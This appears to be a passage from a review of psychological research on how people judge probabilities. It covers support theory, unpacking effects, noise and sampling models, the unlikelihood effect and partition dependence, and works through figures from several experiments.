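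Forgetting cannot explain why the probabilities for the four college majors added up to more than 100%, because the instructions named all four. Naming a possibility may instead draw attention to something a person already knows. In the experiment about Greg, one group judged the chance that he majored in economics "rather than another social science". A smaller group of 31 judged economics "rather than Political Science, Psychology, or Sociology". The longer wording added no information, but it reduced the total for Greg's four majors from 148% to 134% when participants knew only about his logic course. For another student, Lisa, the total fell from 138% to 127%. Explicit subadditivity predicts the remaining excess over 100%, since the other three majors were still grouped in a single question.

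Koehler and colleagues suggest that people combine the alternatives into one composite picture and compare the evidence with that. Suppose a burglar had a key to a shop, and all four suspects work there and have keys. Someone who compares one suspect with "another employee" may treat the key as equally good evidence for both. But "another employee" could be any of three people with keys, so this comparison makes the named suspect seem too likely.

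*Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) examines how much each alternative contributes to a composite hypothesis. In its example, a popular incumbent faces three challengers. Someone judging the incumbent's chances may think only of reasons the incumbent could lose, such as a scandal, without considering who would win instead. Asked about the weakest challenger, the same person is more likely to think of each stronger rival in turn. This would explain why people neglect the alternatives to a strong option. In four experiments, the weight an alternative received depended on both the alternative itself and the others it was packed with. The final model accounted for nearly all the variation in the answers. It describes where neglect occurs but does not establish the thinking that produces it.

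People may also be unable to keep many alternatives in mind at once. Working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using, might have room for only two or three alternatives when there are seven. Sprenger and colleagues tested this with 167 people, who learned what four regular customers ordered from an eight-dish menu at an imaginary diner over 50 days. Participants then tried to remember one, four, six or eight letters while judging how likely a customer was to order each dish.

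The eight answers for each customer should have totalled 100%, but the average total was 262% with one letter to remember and 272% with eight. In a second experiment, 73 students judged the dishes while pressing keys in response to musical tones. Sprenger and colleagues left two of the eight dishes out of this analysis, so the correct total was 88%. The students' total was 177% when the tones came in a fixed order and 192% when the order was random, which demanded more attention.

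Both increases were statistically significant, and in the first experiment people with larger working memories gave lower totals. But distraction accounts for only a small part of the excess. People who had to remember just one letter gave totals that were 162 points too high, and having to remember seven more added about 10 points. The extra letters also had no measurable effect on how well people ranked the dishes from least to most likely.

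A third experiment instead distracted people while they were learning the customers' orders. They later gave higher probabilities, even though they made these judgments with full attention. The number of alternatives they could recall statistically accounted for the whole effect. HyGene, the computer model of memory that the researchers were testing, had predicted the opposite, that better learning would raise the totals. The result is good evidence for the reminding explanation, because people who remembered fewer alternatives gave a higher probability to the dish they were asked about.

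### Does the question hint at the answer?

These explanations all assume that the question changes how people think about evidence they already have. The objection to the medical studies, that a question can work as a hint, challenges that assumption.

Tversky and Koehler tested this objection using randomly chosen questions. They asked 196 Stanford undergraduates to write down the last digit of their telephone number, and then to estimate the percentage of married couples in the United States with exactly that many children. The students knew that the digit revealed nothing about families, and the three with the most accurate answers would each win $10. Even so, the average estimates for zero to nine children added up to 199%, according to Tversky and Koehler's account, quoted in the course notes *PO 4700*.

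The medians totalled 180%, though they are weaker evidence of inconsistency. The averages for zero, one, two and three children were each above 25%, and those four alone totalled 145%, so the result does not come only from a habit of exaggerating small percentages.

The medical students who judged survival and death in hospital faced a question with two outcomes. Brenner and Koehler note that when people judge one specific possibility against another, the two probabilities typically add up to 100%.

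This reply is weaker than it looks, because asking for a number might itself change how people judge the outcomes. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* (2023) argues that a person giving a number is in effect dividing a 100-point scale between two possibilities. This draws attention to the one the question did not emphasise, so the person considers both fairly. People might therefore feel too certain of whichever outcome they are asked about and still give numbers that add up correctly.

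The two-outcome rule also has exceptions. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals above and below 100%, and revised the formula of support theory to allow for them. The telephone experiment is the stronger answer to the objection because it does not depend on this rule.

### Consistent beliefs with noisy recall

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people estimate a probability by counting how many of their memories contain the event. They reject the idea that people replace probability theory with rules of thumb. In their account, people's beliefs are consistent, but people misread each memory with some small probability d. They may count a memory that contains the event as one that doesn't, and the reverse mistake is equally likely.

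Random mistakes might seem to cancel out, but they do so only for an event with a probability of 50%. Suppose that a person has 100 relevant memories, that 5 of them contain the event, and that d is 10%. On average, the person misses half of one genuine case and wrongly counts 9.5 of the other 95. The estimate comes out at 14%. Averaging the answers of many such people would still give 14%, because rare events leave far more room for false positives than for misses. In general, the average estimate is

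P(A) + d − 2d × P(A).

Now suppose a category covers 20 of the 100 memories and has four equal parts of 5. The average estimate is 26% for the whole category and 14% for each part, so the parts add up to 56%, which is 30 points more than the estimate for the whole. With n parts, this gap is (n − 1) × d, so it grows with the number of separate questions.

In the same model, the average estimates for two complementary outcomes add up to 100%. An event with a true share of 20% gets an average estimate of 26%, and its opposite gets 74%. Costello and Watts count this as an advantage over support theory, which they say needs a separate assumption to get the same result. However, Idson and colleagues found exceptions to this result, which count against both theories.

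Costello and Watts also derived a test that gives noise a chance to cancel out. They rearranged the rule for two events that may overlap:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Noise biases all four estimates, but on average the two added terms contain as much bias as the two subtracted terms. The equation should therefore average zero if people's underlying beliefs are consistent. In two experiments, Costello and Watts found averages very close to zero. They argue that rules of thumb could explain this result only if the errors they produced happened to match exactly.

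The Bayesian sampler is a related model in which people imagine a few cases instead of searching through noisy memories. They know that a small sample can mislead, so they adjust their answers away from the extremes. One version of the adjustment adds one case with the event and one without it, so someone who imagines ten cases and never sees the event would answer 1 in 12, or about 8%, instead of 0%.

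For rare events, this can create a large gap between the estimate for the whole harm and the total for its separate routes. If a person imagines ten cases and the harm occurs in none of them, they give it a probability of about 8%. If they imagine ten cases for each of four routes and none of the routes occurs, they also give each route about 8%, for a total of about 33%. With 100 cases per estimate, the whole harm would get about 1% and the four routes about 4% in total. A person who thinks for longer, and so imagines more cases, should show a smaller gap in percentage points.

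### Where the explanations disagree

In the noise model, the gap depends only on how many parts people judge and how often they misread their memories, so evidence about the parts should not change it. The enhancement effect seems to contradict this, because people's probabilities for the same four majors totalled 142% given a physics course and 218% given a statistics course. For a complete list of n parts, the model gives a total of 100% plus (n − 2) × d, where d is the rate of misreading, so these totals would require values of d of 21% and 59%. At 59%, people would misread their memories more than half the time. But Costello and Watts limit their model to simple probabilities, and the chance of a major given a particular course is conditional, so this test may be unfair.

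The telephone experiment is a fairer test because it asked for simple percentages. Ignoring couples with ten or more children, the model needs a d of about 12%, which is plausible, to produce a total of 199% across ten categories. It then predicts the largest overestimates for the rarest family sizes, about 11 points for a size with a true share of 5% and only 5 points for one with 30%. But the students made their largest error on couples with two children, the most common number, so noise could explain the total but not the pattern of errors.

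The distraction experiments fit both explanations, because having more to remember might make people consider fewer rival dishes or misread their memories more often. An eight-item total of 262% corresponds to a misreading rate (d) of 27%, close to the 25% that Costello and Watts used in their simulations.

Support theory and the basic noise model differ most clearly in their predictions for a single question that names the parts of an event. Support theory predicts a higher answer, because the names bring more evidence to mind. The basic noise model predicts the same average answer, because "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" and "natural causes" refer to the same memories, and people misread those memories at the same rate. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler report that naming the parts of an event raises its judged probability, and that naming the parts of its alternative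 lowers it. The lawyers who judged trial outcomes responded in the same way.

Noise therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though it may account for much of the excess when people give a separate number for every part. A sampling model could explain the effect of names with the added assumption that names lead people to imagine cases they would otherwise have missed. The model would then include the reminding process that support theory proposes.

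## When does splitting leave the estimate unchanged or lower it?

Naming the members of a category can also lower its judged probability. In one experiment, students thought "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" was less likely than "death from a natural cause". This decrease is as inconsistent as the increases in earlier experiments. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) cite that result from their earlier work and report a new experiment designed to explain it.

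### Typical and atypical members

In the new experiment, 162 first-year students in England and the United States judged eight short scenarios. One was about Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". Tarantulas, unlike horses, are a typical example of a pet that a child might hate.

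Two more groups spent a minute memorising a list of words that included either "tarantulas" or "horses" before answering the packed question, so the animal was fresh in their minds even though the question didn't mention it.

| Version of the question | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Packed | 56.2% |
| Typical member named | 57.3% |
| Atypical member named | 44.6% |
| Packed, after memorising a typical member | 55.1% |
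| Packed, after memorising an atypical member | 55.0% |

Naming an atypical member lowered the estimate by almost 12 points, and nothing else made a clear difference. Reminding students of horses did not change their answer unless the horses were part of what they were judging. However, the experiment had only seven usable scenarios, and the overall pattern was statistically reliable across students but not across scenarios, so it may not hold for every kind of category.

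Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*. Naming typical members of a category made no difference. For example, people judged a businessman equally likely to deal with "a European country" and with "England, France, or some other European country". Naming atypical members lowered the estimate. These results challenge support theory, which Rottenstreich had helped to extend seven years earlier.

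To explain the results, Sloman and his colleagues suggest that people interpret a category narrowly, through its typical members. "Death from disease" probably makes people think of cancer and heart attacks, so naming those two diseases changes the estimate little. But they found that asking about "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" lowered the estimate. This wording makes people think of three less common causes of death instead of cancer and heart attacks, and they give little thought to cancer even though "any other disease" still covers it.

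Under this account, splitting can also raise the estimate. A named member that is atypical but has strong evidence behind it can replace weaker examples and make the category seem more likely. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai report in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* that the 2004 experiments also supported this prediction.

A similar pattern appears when people estimate time. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014), in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, asked 152 Italian students how long they would need to format a document. When the question mentioned the quick jobs of adding italics and boldface "among other things", students gave significantly shorter estimates than they did for the plain question. Mentioning a slow job, inserting phonetic symbols, produced the longest estimates, but these were not significantly longer than those for the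 plain question. The document was the same in every version, so mentioning the quick jobs could not have shortened the task.

### Why support theory cannot produce a fall

Under support theory, naming a member can add support to a description but never reduce it. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest three possible corrections to the theory: allowing support to be negative, letting named members replace others, or assuming that people average the support for different members instead of adding it up.

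Suppose, with invented figures, that "disease" makes someone think of cancer and heart disease, each with a support of 8, and that the alternative to disease also has a support of 8. The question then names cirrhosis, which has a support of 2. If the person adds the support values, support for disease rises from 16 to 18 and its judged probability rises from 67% to 69%. If the person averages them, support falls from 8 to 6 and the probability falls from 50% to 43%.

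There is some evidence that people do average. In a 1999 study by Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood, participants read about Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious single woman. They found more support for "Linda is a journalist" than for "Linda is a journalist or a realtor". Carlson and Yates had found the same error a decade earlier. The error did not appear when the question was about a randomly selected American. Hadjichristidis and his co-authors therefore suggest that people average when they judge by resemblance, as with Linda, and add when they judge by frequency. On this view, the same list could lower the estimate of someone who judges by resemblance and raise the estimate of someone who judges by frequency.

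Support theory also predicts that the judged probabilities of two complementary outcomes will add up to exactly 100%, but Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) found totals below 100% when there was little support for either outcome. Someone who has almost no reason to believe either of two statements might give each one 40%, even though one of them must be true. This is probably because the person notices how weak the evidence is for the statement in the question and forgets that the evidence for the other is just as weak. The formula that Koehler and colleagues fitted to the college majors cannot produce this result, because it allows for people giving the alternatives too little weight but not too much.

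These results show that a rise is less dependable than support theory implies, though they don't rule out the rises the theory was built to explain. Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted that naming a category's members would raise the estimate in three problems, and found the rise in two. In one of those two, naming a hung jury probably reminded people of a possibility they had overlooked for avoiding a guilty verdict.

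### Similar examples and varied ones

The choice of members also matters when they are all about equally typical. Hadjichristidis and colleagues studied this in four experiments on diversity with 1,115 people. In one question, an Italian businessman might travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city". In another version, the cities were Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. The researchers matched the two sets for typicality and support, but people gave higher probabilities when the examples were more varied.

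The differences were modest. Participants answered on an 11-point scale from 0% to 100%. In a pilot study of 12 events, their averages convert to 49% for similar examples and 55% for varied ones. A larger study of the same events gave 49% and 54%. In the pilot, the average for the packed description, which named no examples, fell between the two. Naming three similar examples may therefore make a category seem slightly less likely than naming none.

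People who read about Warsaw, Budapest and Prague may think the question is about Eastern Europe. If so, they are answering a different question, and a lower probability is reasonable. The same objection applies to the experiment with horses, although every version of that question stated the alternative, "as opposed to loving all pets", which should have made the category clear.

To test the objection, the researchers told 102 people that Paolo had predicted a holiday for Maria in, say, "Austria, Germany, Switzerland or some other European country". Participants then judged whether facts such as a trip to Denmark supported the prediction. Those who had read similar examples made more mistakes overall. So misreading is a problem, but it was clear for only three of the 12 categories, all of them vague, such as presents for a mother. The effect of varied examples was about as large for the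 other nine.

It is not known why people who read varied examples gave higher probabilities. Another possible explanation is that varied examples help people think of more of what the category includes. In an experiment with 494 people, those who had read varied examples later listed items from slightly more subcategories (2.99 on average, compared with 2.76), but this difference did not account for their higher probabilities.

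### When detail makes an event harder to picture

In the six studies in *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found that extra detail could often make an event seem less likely, especially when people could already bring the details to mind easily. They argue that people treat the effort of processing a longer description as a sign that the event is unlikely. For example, "two, four or six" takes more effort to process than "an even number" but tells people nothing new about a die roll.

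This explanation applies even if the named members are typical. It implies that a list may raise estimates by reminding people of things they had missed, and lower them by making the event seem more complicated. The reminders should matter more to someone who has not thought about the subject, and the complexity to someone who already knows what is on the list. The same list could therefore raise a beginner's estimate and lower an expert's.

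Biswas, Keller and Burman (2012), in *Making probability judgments of future product failures*, found that consumers who imagined reasons why a product might fail thought failure was more likely than did consumers who imagined none. As the number of imagined reasons grew, the estimates rose and then began to fall. A longer list of reasons to expect an event therefore does not always produce a higher estimate.

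### When the total is already known

In all these experiments, people had to estimate a probability themselves. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) instead told 376 participants that everyone had a 58% chance of catching a bacterial infection from a flea bite. Participants then moved an unnumbered slider that ran from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely", and the researchers converted its position to a score out of 100.

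| What participants read after the 58% total | Average position on the slider |
|---|---|
| One flea causes the infection in 58% of people | 56.2 |
| Seven fleas can cause it, with no separate figures | 61.1 |
| Seven fleas can cause it, with a small percentage for each | 47.9 |

Naming the fleas raised the score by about 5 points, as support theory predicts. Adding a percentage for each flea, such as 8%, lowered it to about 8 points below the score for a single flea. Karmarkar and Kupor call this drop the unlikelihood effect. They suggest that small percentages make people think of reasons the outcome might not happen, and that people combine these thoughts in a way closer to averaging than adding.

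Even one very small path can have this effect. People who read that a medicine gave 70% of users a headache rated the risk 7.5 out of 10. Others read that it gave 70.001% of users a headache, 70% through one protein and 0.001% through another, and rated the risk 6.9, although it was slightly higher. Larger paths can also have this effect. An 86% chance of an allergic reaction was rated 77 out of 100 when it came from a single pollen, but 70 when it was divided into 46% and 40%. According to Medical Xpress (2022), about 27% of people carry at least one copy of a gene that can cause Alzheimer's disease, but the risk seems less urgent when it is presented as 25% with one copy and 2% with two.

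Unlike the doctors and search planners, who had to produce the probabilities themselves, these participants were shown the total and only had to translate 58% into a position on a slider. A lower score could mean that they felt less worried or that they had misunderstood the figures.

Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, found strong evidence of misunderstanding. They reanalysed the original data and found that most people had answered close to the stated total, while a small group had given very low scores. Such a group can lower the mean considerably. For example, if one person in six averages the seven percentages and answers 8%, and everyone else answers 58%, the mean falls from 58% to about 50%.

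Ingendahl and his co-authors then repeated the flea experiment and asked people to explain their answers. Some had averaged the percentages. The effect disappeared among those who mentioned the 58% total. In larger experiments, a pie chart reduced the effect to about a third of its usual size. It disappeared when people first solved a similar problem, adding up the shares of a town's residents who owned different makes of car.

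The effect was harder to correct in other scenarios. One group read about 21 ways in which a lack of vitamin B12 could harm the immune system, with percentages that added up to 96%, but was not told the total. A pie chart reduced the effect by only about a third. In the scenario with two pollens, practising addition reduced the effect by more than half but did not remove it. Misunderstanding therefore explains much of the unlikelihood effect, though perhaps not all of it. When a total is published with its parts, some readers are still likely to come away with a figure that is far too low.

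### Where a mental search starts

A single model can produce both rises and falls in the estimate after splitting when the total is unknown. In the model from *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017), people judge a probability by moving through possible explanations one at a time. At each step, they compare their current explanation with another one and switch if the new one is more likely. If it is less likely, they switch only sometimes, and the less likely it is relative to the current one, the less often they switch. Their estimate for a category is the share of steps they spend inside it.

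After enough steps, this procedure gives the correct answer wherever it starts. But people take only a limited number of steps, so the starting point affects their answer. If a question names some explanations, the procedure starts from those. Otherwise it starts from an explanation that comes to mind because it is common.

Suppose a patient has one of six illnesses. A common stomach illness has a probability of 60%, a rare stomach illness has 1%, and four illnesses that do not affect the stomach share the other 39% equally. The correct probability of a stomach illness is 61%. At each step, the doctor considers one of the other five illnesses at random.

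A doctor who starts with the common illness rarely finds a more likely alternative, and has an 87% chance of still considering a stomach illness at the second step. A doctor who starts with the rare illness always switches, because every alternative is more likely. Only one of the five alternatives is a stomach illness, so the chance of considering one at the second step is 20%.

| Where the search starts | Average estimate after 5 steps | Average estimate after 100 steps |
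|---|---|---|
| The common stomach illness | 81% | 62% |
| Any illness, chosen in proportion to its probability | 61% | 61% |
| The rare stomach illness | 50% | 60% |

These figures count the starting point as the first step. They show how naming a typical member can raise an estimate and naming an atypical one can lower it, even when the doctor's knowledge of the illnesses is perfectly consistent. The model also predicts that both effects shrink as people think longer.

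Dasgupta and colleagues tested the model with a guessing game. Participants learned that a scene contained, for example, a table, and judged the chance that it also contained an object beginning with C. Some questions named typical objects ("a chair, a computer, a curtain"), some named atypical ones ("a cannon, a cow, a canoe"), and some named none. Every list ended with "or any other object" beginning with that letter. Among 59 people, naming typical objects raised the estimate and naming atypical ones lowered it.

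In a second experiment, with 180 people, the researchers paired the same lists with different scenes. A crosswalk, for example, is typical near a road but not near a sink. Lists that did not suit the scene lowered the estimates, but lists that suited it did not raise them. How typical an item is therefore depends on the evidence as well as the category, so a list that has no effect in one case may lower the estimate in another.

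Across these studies, splitting lowered estimates more consistently than it raised them. Dasgupta and his co-authors suggest that Sloman and colleagues found no rise because their participants had no deadline, whereas people in the guessing game had 20 seconds. In simulations, the rise fades sooner than the fall as the search continues. The difference in deadlines may be part of the explanation, but the second experiment also had a 20-second deadline and showed no rise.

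Attempts to limit people's thinking also gave mixed results. When people had only five seconds to answer, faster responses showed a larger rise in estimates but not a significantly larger fall. When people had to remember three digits, only the fall grew. The model's central idea, that the starting point pushes estimates up or down, has better support than its predictions about time and attention.

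The model also explains why naming weak alternatives to an event can make the event seem more likely. If a doctor weighs a respiratory disease against "gastroenteritis, stomach cancer, or any other gastrointestinal disease", those unlikely examples lower the estimate for gastrointestinal disease, so the estimate for respiratory disease goes up. Similarly, a report that lists only far-fetched ways for a project to succeed could raise readers' estimate of the chance that it fails.

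### Which direction to expect

The lowered estimates in this section were single answers for a whole category. Separate estimates for each member could still add up to more than the estimate for the whole. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which presents a later version of the Bayesian sampler, still predicts that they usually will. A list of obscure routes to a harm could therefore lower a reviewer's overall estimate, even if the same reviewer's estimates for the individual routes add up to more than that.

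The table gives the most likely direction for a single answer about the whole category. Most of the evidence comes from students and online volunteers, so it is a weaker guide to how experts will respond.

| Is the total given? | What the description names | Expected change | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Typical members that people already have in mind | Little or none, with a possible rise when time is short | Sloman and colleagues; Dasgupta and colleagues |
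| No | Forgotten members with strong evidence behind them | Rise | Rottenstreich and Tversky's trial problem |
| No | Atypical members with weak evidence behind them | Fall | Hadjichristidis and colleagues; Sloman and colleagues; Dasgupta and colleagues |
| No | Familiar members in a long or complicated description | Possible fall | Redden and Frederick |
| No | Varied members instead of similar ones | Slightly higher than with similar members | Hadjichristidis and colleagues |
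| Yes | Causes without separate probabilities | Small rise | Karmarkar and Kupor |
| Yes | Causes with a smaller probability for each | Fall on average, often because a minority give very low answers | Karmarkar and Kupor; Ingendahl and colleagues |

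## What happens when the listed possibilities must add up to 100%?

If answers must add up to 100%, nobody can give the outcomes of a heart attack a total of 164%. But people still have to divide the 100 points among the listed categories, and they tend to do so too evenly. A category therefore gets a larger share when the form splits it into more lines. This effect is called partition dependence, after the partition, which is the form's complete list of non-overlapping categories. It may be one reason why the Stanford doctors' estimates moved by 19 points even though their answers had to add up to 100%.

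### Starting from equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every entry on the list the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The starting probability, 1/n for a list of n entries, is called an ignorance prior because someone with no information might assign it to each possibility.

Equal shares depend on how the possibilities are listed, even though they may seem the only fair answer for someone who knows nothing. If an airline has lost a suitcase, a clerk with no information about where it is gives Paris 50% when the form lists "Paris" and "somewhere else", but 25% when it lists Paris, Rome, Madrid and "somewhere else".

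Most people know something, so their answers fall between equal shares and what they really believe. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a judged probability as a weighted mixture of the two. In its simplest form,

P(i) = (1 − λ) × q(i) + λ/n.

Here q(i) is the person's underlying belief about entry i, n is the number of entries, and λ is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. People report exactly what they believe when λ is 0, and ignore their beliefs and divide the total equally when λ is 1.

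Suppose λ is 0.3 and a reviewer believes a category has a 10% probability. When it is one of four entries, the reviewer assigns it 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 25%, or 14.5%. Splitting the category into three makes six entries, three of which belong to it, so its total rises to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%, or 22%.

| How the form divides the possibilities | Total for the category | Total for everything else |
|---|---|---|
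| The category is one of four entries | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| The category is divided into three, making six entries | 22% | 78% |
| A different entry is divided into three, making six entries | 12% | 88% |

The answers always add up to 100%, and the reviewer's belief never changes. The last row shows that a form's designer can also lower a category's probability by adding detail to other categories.

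When someone divides one of n entries into k parts, its total rises by

λ × (k/(n + k − 1) − 1/n).

The underlying belief q does not appear in this formula, so a category that the reviewer thinks deserves only 1% also gains 7.5 points, rising from 8.2% to 15.7%. An expert who is confident of 1% seems very unlikely to write down 15.7%, so λ is probably smaller for events that people firmly believe are rare. The formula still shows why rare events are the main concern, since even a weak pull towards equal shares can be large compared with 1%.

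### Stock indices and a society of decision analysts

*Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005), a chapter of *Experimental Business Research*, gives the figures from two of Fox and Clemen's experiments. In one, business students who had studied probability and decision trees estimated where two stock indices would close at the end of the year. They rated their knowledge of the American NASDAQ index at 7 out of 10, while their median rating for the Jakarta index was 0.

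Each student worked with two lists of four ranges. One list had three ranges up to 4,000 and one above it, while the other had one range up to 4,000 and three above it. The last digit of a student's telephone number decided which index went with which list, and the students wrote in the index names themselves.

They could therefore see that the ranges were not a hint about the answer, as in Tversky and Koehler's experiment with telephone digits.

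In the other experiment, Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society how many members the society would have in five years. Many of them study or practise probability elicitation for a living. Half saw a list with one range above 1,000 members and four below, and the other half saw a list with four above and one below.

The table gives the median answers. The last column is the value of λ that the simple model needs to produce both medians.

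| Who judged | Event | As one entry | As several entries | Equal shares would give | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25% | 75% | 25% and 75% | 1.0 |
| Business students | NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 25% | 50% | 25% and 75% | 0.5 |
| Decision analysts | Society has more than 1,000 members | 12% | 27% | 20% and 80% | 0.25 |

For the Jakarta index, the median student divided 100 by four. For NASDAQ, the medians fit an underlying belief of 25% and a pull toward equal probabilities that was half as strong. The analysts' medians fit a belief of about 9% and an even weaker pull, but the list still more than doubled their estimate.

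Professional knowledge of probability did not make the analysts immune to the effect. The comparison doesn't show that training in decision analysis halves the effect again, because the analysts were judging their own society, which they presumably knew better than the students knew the stock market. They also had no telephone digit to show them that the ranges were arbitrary, so some may have treated the ranges as a clue to the society's size.

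Better evidence that knowing the subject helps comes from an experiment by See, Fox and Rottenstreich, which Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe. The two stock indices differ in many ways besides familiarity, but this experiment controlled how much people knew. Participants saw objects flash on a screen in one of four shapes and one of two colours, and later estimated how often each shape and colour had appeared. Their estimates were biased towards 1/4 for shapes and 1/2 for colours. When the objects appeared more slowly and more often, the bias became significantly weaker but did not disappear.

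An expert who distrusts a single figure may give a range instead, such as 5% to 20%. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009) reports two studies of non-experts in which the lower and upper figures also depended on the partition. When the wording suggested one partition and the facts of the problem required another, some participants widened their range to cover the probabilities implied by both.

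Experts now often answer questionnaires on their own instead of talking to an interviewer, which adds a complication. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* models an expert's answer as a mixture of the underlying belief, a pull towards giving each listed possibility an equal share, and pulls towards the expert's previous answers. In a long questionnaire, one list could therefore affect answers about another.

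### When there is nothing to forget

Support theory's main explanation, that details bring more evidence to mind, works well for ignition faults or a hung jury. It works less well for "more than 1,000 members", because decision analysts already know that 1,300 is more than 1,000. The equal-shares account can explain why the probability of such a category changes even when people haven't forgotten any of the possibilities in it, because the account depends on the number of entries, not on what they call to mind.

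Fox and Clemen also tried to separate the two explanations directly. They asked how likely it was that a business school other than Wharton would rank first in *Business Week*'s next ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford within that single entry did not raise its probability, but giving each school its own entry raised the total significantly. The schools were so famous that people probably had them in mind already, so this result doesn't show that naming possibilities never matters.

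Support theory can account for the second result as a case of explicit subadditivity, but it doesn't explain why people who know nothing about the Jakarta index would assign exactly 25% to each entry.

Fox and Clemen argue that equal shares also account for part of the pruned fault tree result, but the published averages suggest that this part is fairly small. Under the model, every entry must receive at least λ/n, however unlikely people think it is. The students who saw the full tree gave mischief, one of seven entries, only 5%, so λ cannot have been above 0.35. That would explain at most about 11 of the 33 points that went missing from "all other problems". The mechanics gave mischief 2%, which limits λ to 0.14 and the explained part to about 5 of their 22 points. Most of the shortfall needs another cause, and the natural candidate is the tendency Russo and Kolzow found for people to overlook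 causes they cannot see on the diagram.

The equal-shares model also overlaps with the noise model of Costello and Watts, in which people misread each memory with probability d. Their formula for an average estimate, P + d − 2dP, is the equal-shares formula for a list of two entries, with λ equal to 2d. On longer lists, noise followed by scaling to 100% produces a similar pull. With d at 10%, a category that should get 10% would get 15% as one of four entries, and a total of 27% if it were split into three of six entries. Answers that are too even therefore do not prove that people started from equal shares.

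The round numbers are stronger evidence, because misread memories would not make the median student answer exactly 25%. Another way to distinguish between the explanations is to change only the list of possibilities people have in mind, keeping the event and the scale the same.

### The same event in two wordings

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, varied the number of possibilities by rewording the question. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, that it will or that it won't. Asking whether the hottest day of next week will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day. The event is the same, but dividing 100% equally among the possibilities would give Sunday 50% in the first case and 14% in the second. University of Chicago undergraduates gave median answers of 30% and 15%, respectively.

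The original studies were small, with between 42 and 144 participants each. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of them with 603 Americans recruited online, and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Each participant saw all the questions in the same style of wording. In the table, "two-way wording" suggests that the event will or won't happen, and "list wording" suggests a longer list of possibilities. The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. It is negative where the list wording should give the higher answer.

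| Event | Equal shares, two-way and list wording | Median answers, two-way and list wording | Effect size in the replication | Effect size in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day next week | 50% and 14% | 24% and 15% | 0.25 | 0.55 (three items combined) |
| Michigan wins the scoring title in a seven-team lacrosse league | 50% and 14% | 20% and 15% | 0.15 | as above |
| IBM rises more than the other 29 shares in the Dow Jones index | 50% and 3% | 10% and 5% | 0.08 | as above |
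| The warmest day next week is a weekday | 50% and 71% | 60% and 71% | −0.48 | −0.87 |
| A job applicant, K.T., receives an offer | 50% and 10% | 70% and 50% | 0.40 | 0.47 |

All the effects were smaller than the original ones, though the one for the job offer question came close. The IBM question showed no reliable difference on any of the main tests. The lacrosse question showed a reliable difference between the groups on one test but not on another. The list wording raised answers to the weekday question, so people were not simply giving lower figures whenever they saw that wording.

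In the job-offer question, participants learned that a company would make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants. They then read part of a reference that called K.T. cheerful, bright and hardworking, but somewhat set in her ways. The medians of 70% and 50% are both far above an average applicant's 10% chance.

The individual answers make it less certain that the 20-point gap reflects a pull towards equal shares. Answers within five points of 50%, the equal share under the two-way wording, were no more common under that wording (5%) than under the list wording (8%). The proportion within five points of 10% rose from 16% under the two-way wording to 30% under the list wording, but 10% is both the equal share for the list and the actual rate of job offers. The list wording may have reminded some people of a relevant fact they had ignored, in which case their lower answers were an improvement.

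One in seven is also a sensible answer to the hottest-day question for someone without a forecast, and the list wording made that answer more common.

It is unclear why the IBM question failed. About 41% of people gave an answer of 8% or less under both wordings, so many of them may have thought of the 30 companies without being prompted by the phrasing. Among those who answered this question before the others, the averages did differ, at 22% and 14%, but only one of two tests met the stricter threshold Ding and Feldman had set for such checks. They suspect the effect may be weaker in financial questions, though the Jakarta and NASDAQ results count against that as a general rule.

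### Do the choices change as well?

Fox and Rottenstreich also offered people a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if one named company's shares rose more than those of any other company in the Dow Jones index. Under the two-way wording, 23% took the bet, compared with 11% under the list wording. Ding and Feldman found no such difference, with 21.0% taking it under the two-way wording and 23.8% under the list wording.

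This failed replication tested only one bet, so it is weak evidence about decisions in general. The bet used the IBM question, in which the wording had not reliably changed people's estimates either, so there was little reason to expect it to change their choices. The original researchers paid some participants according to their choices, while everyone in the replication received a fixed fee.

The bet also had a break-even point of 20%, the chance of winning above which a $50 prize is worth more on average than a certain $10. The median estimates were 10% and 5%, so someone with either estimate should take the $10. The lawyers in Fox and Birke's study, whose settlement advice did change with added detail, may have been closer to their break-even point.

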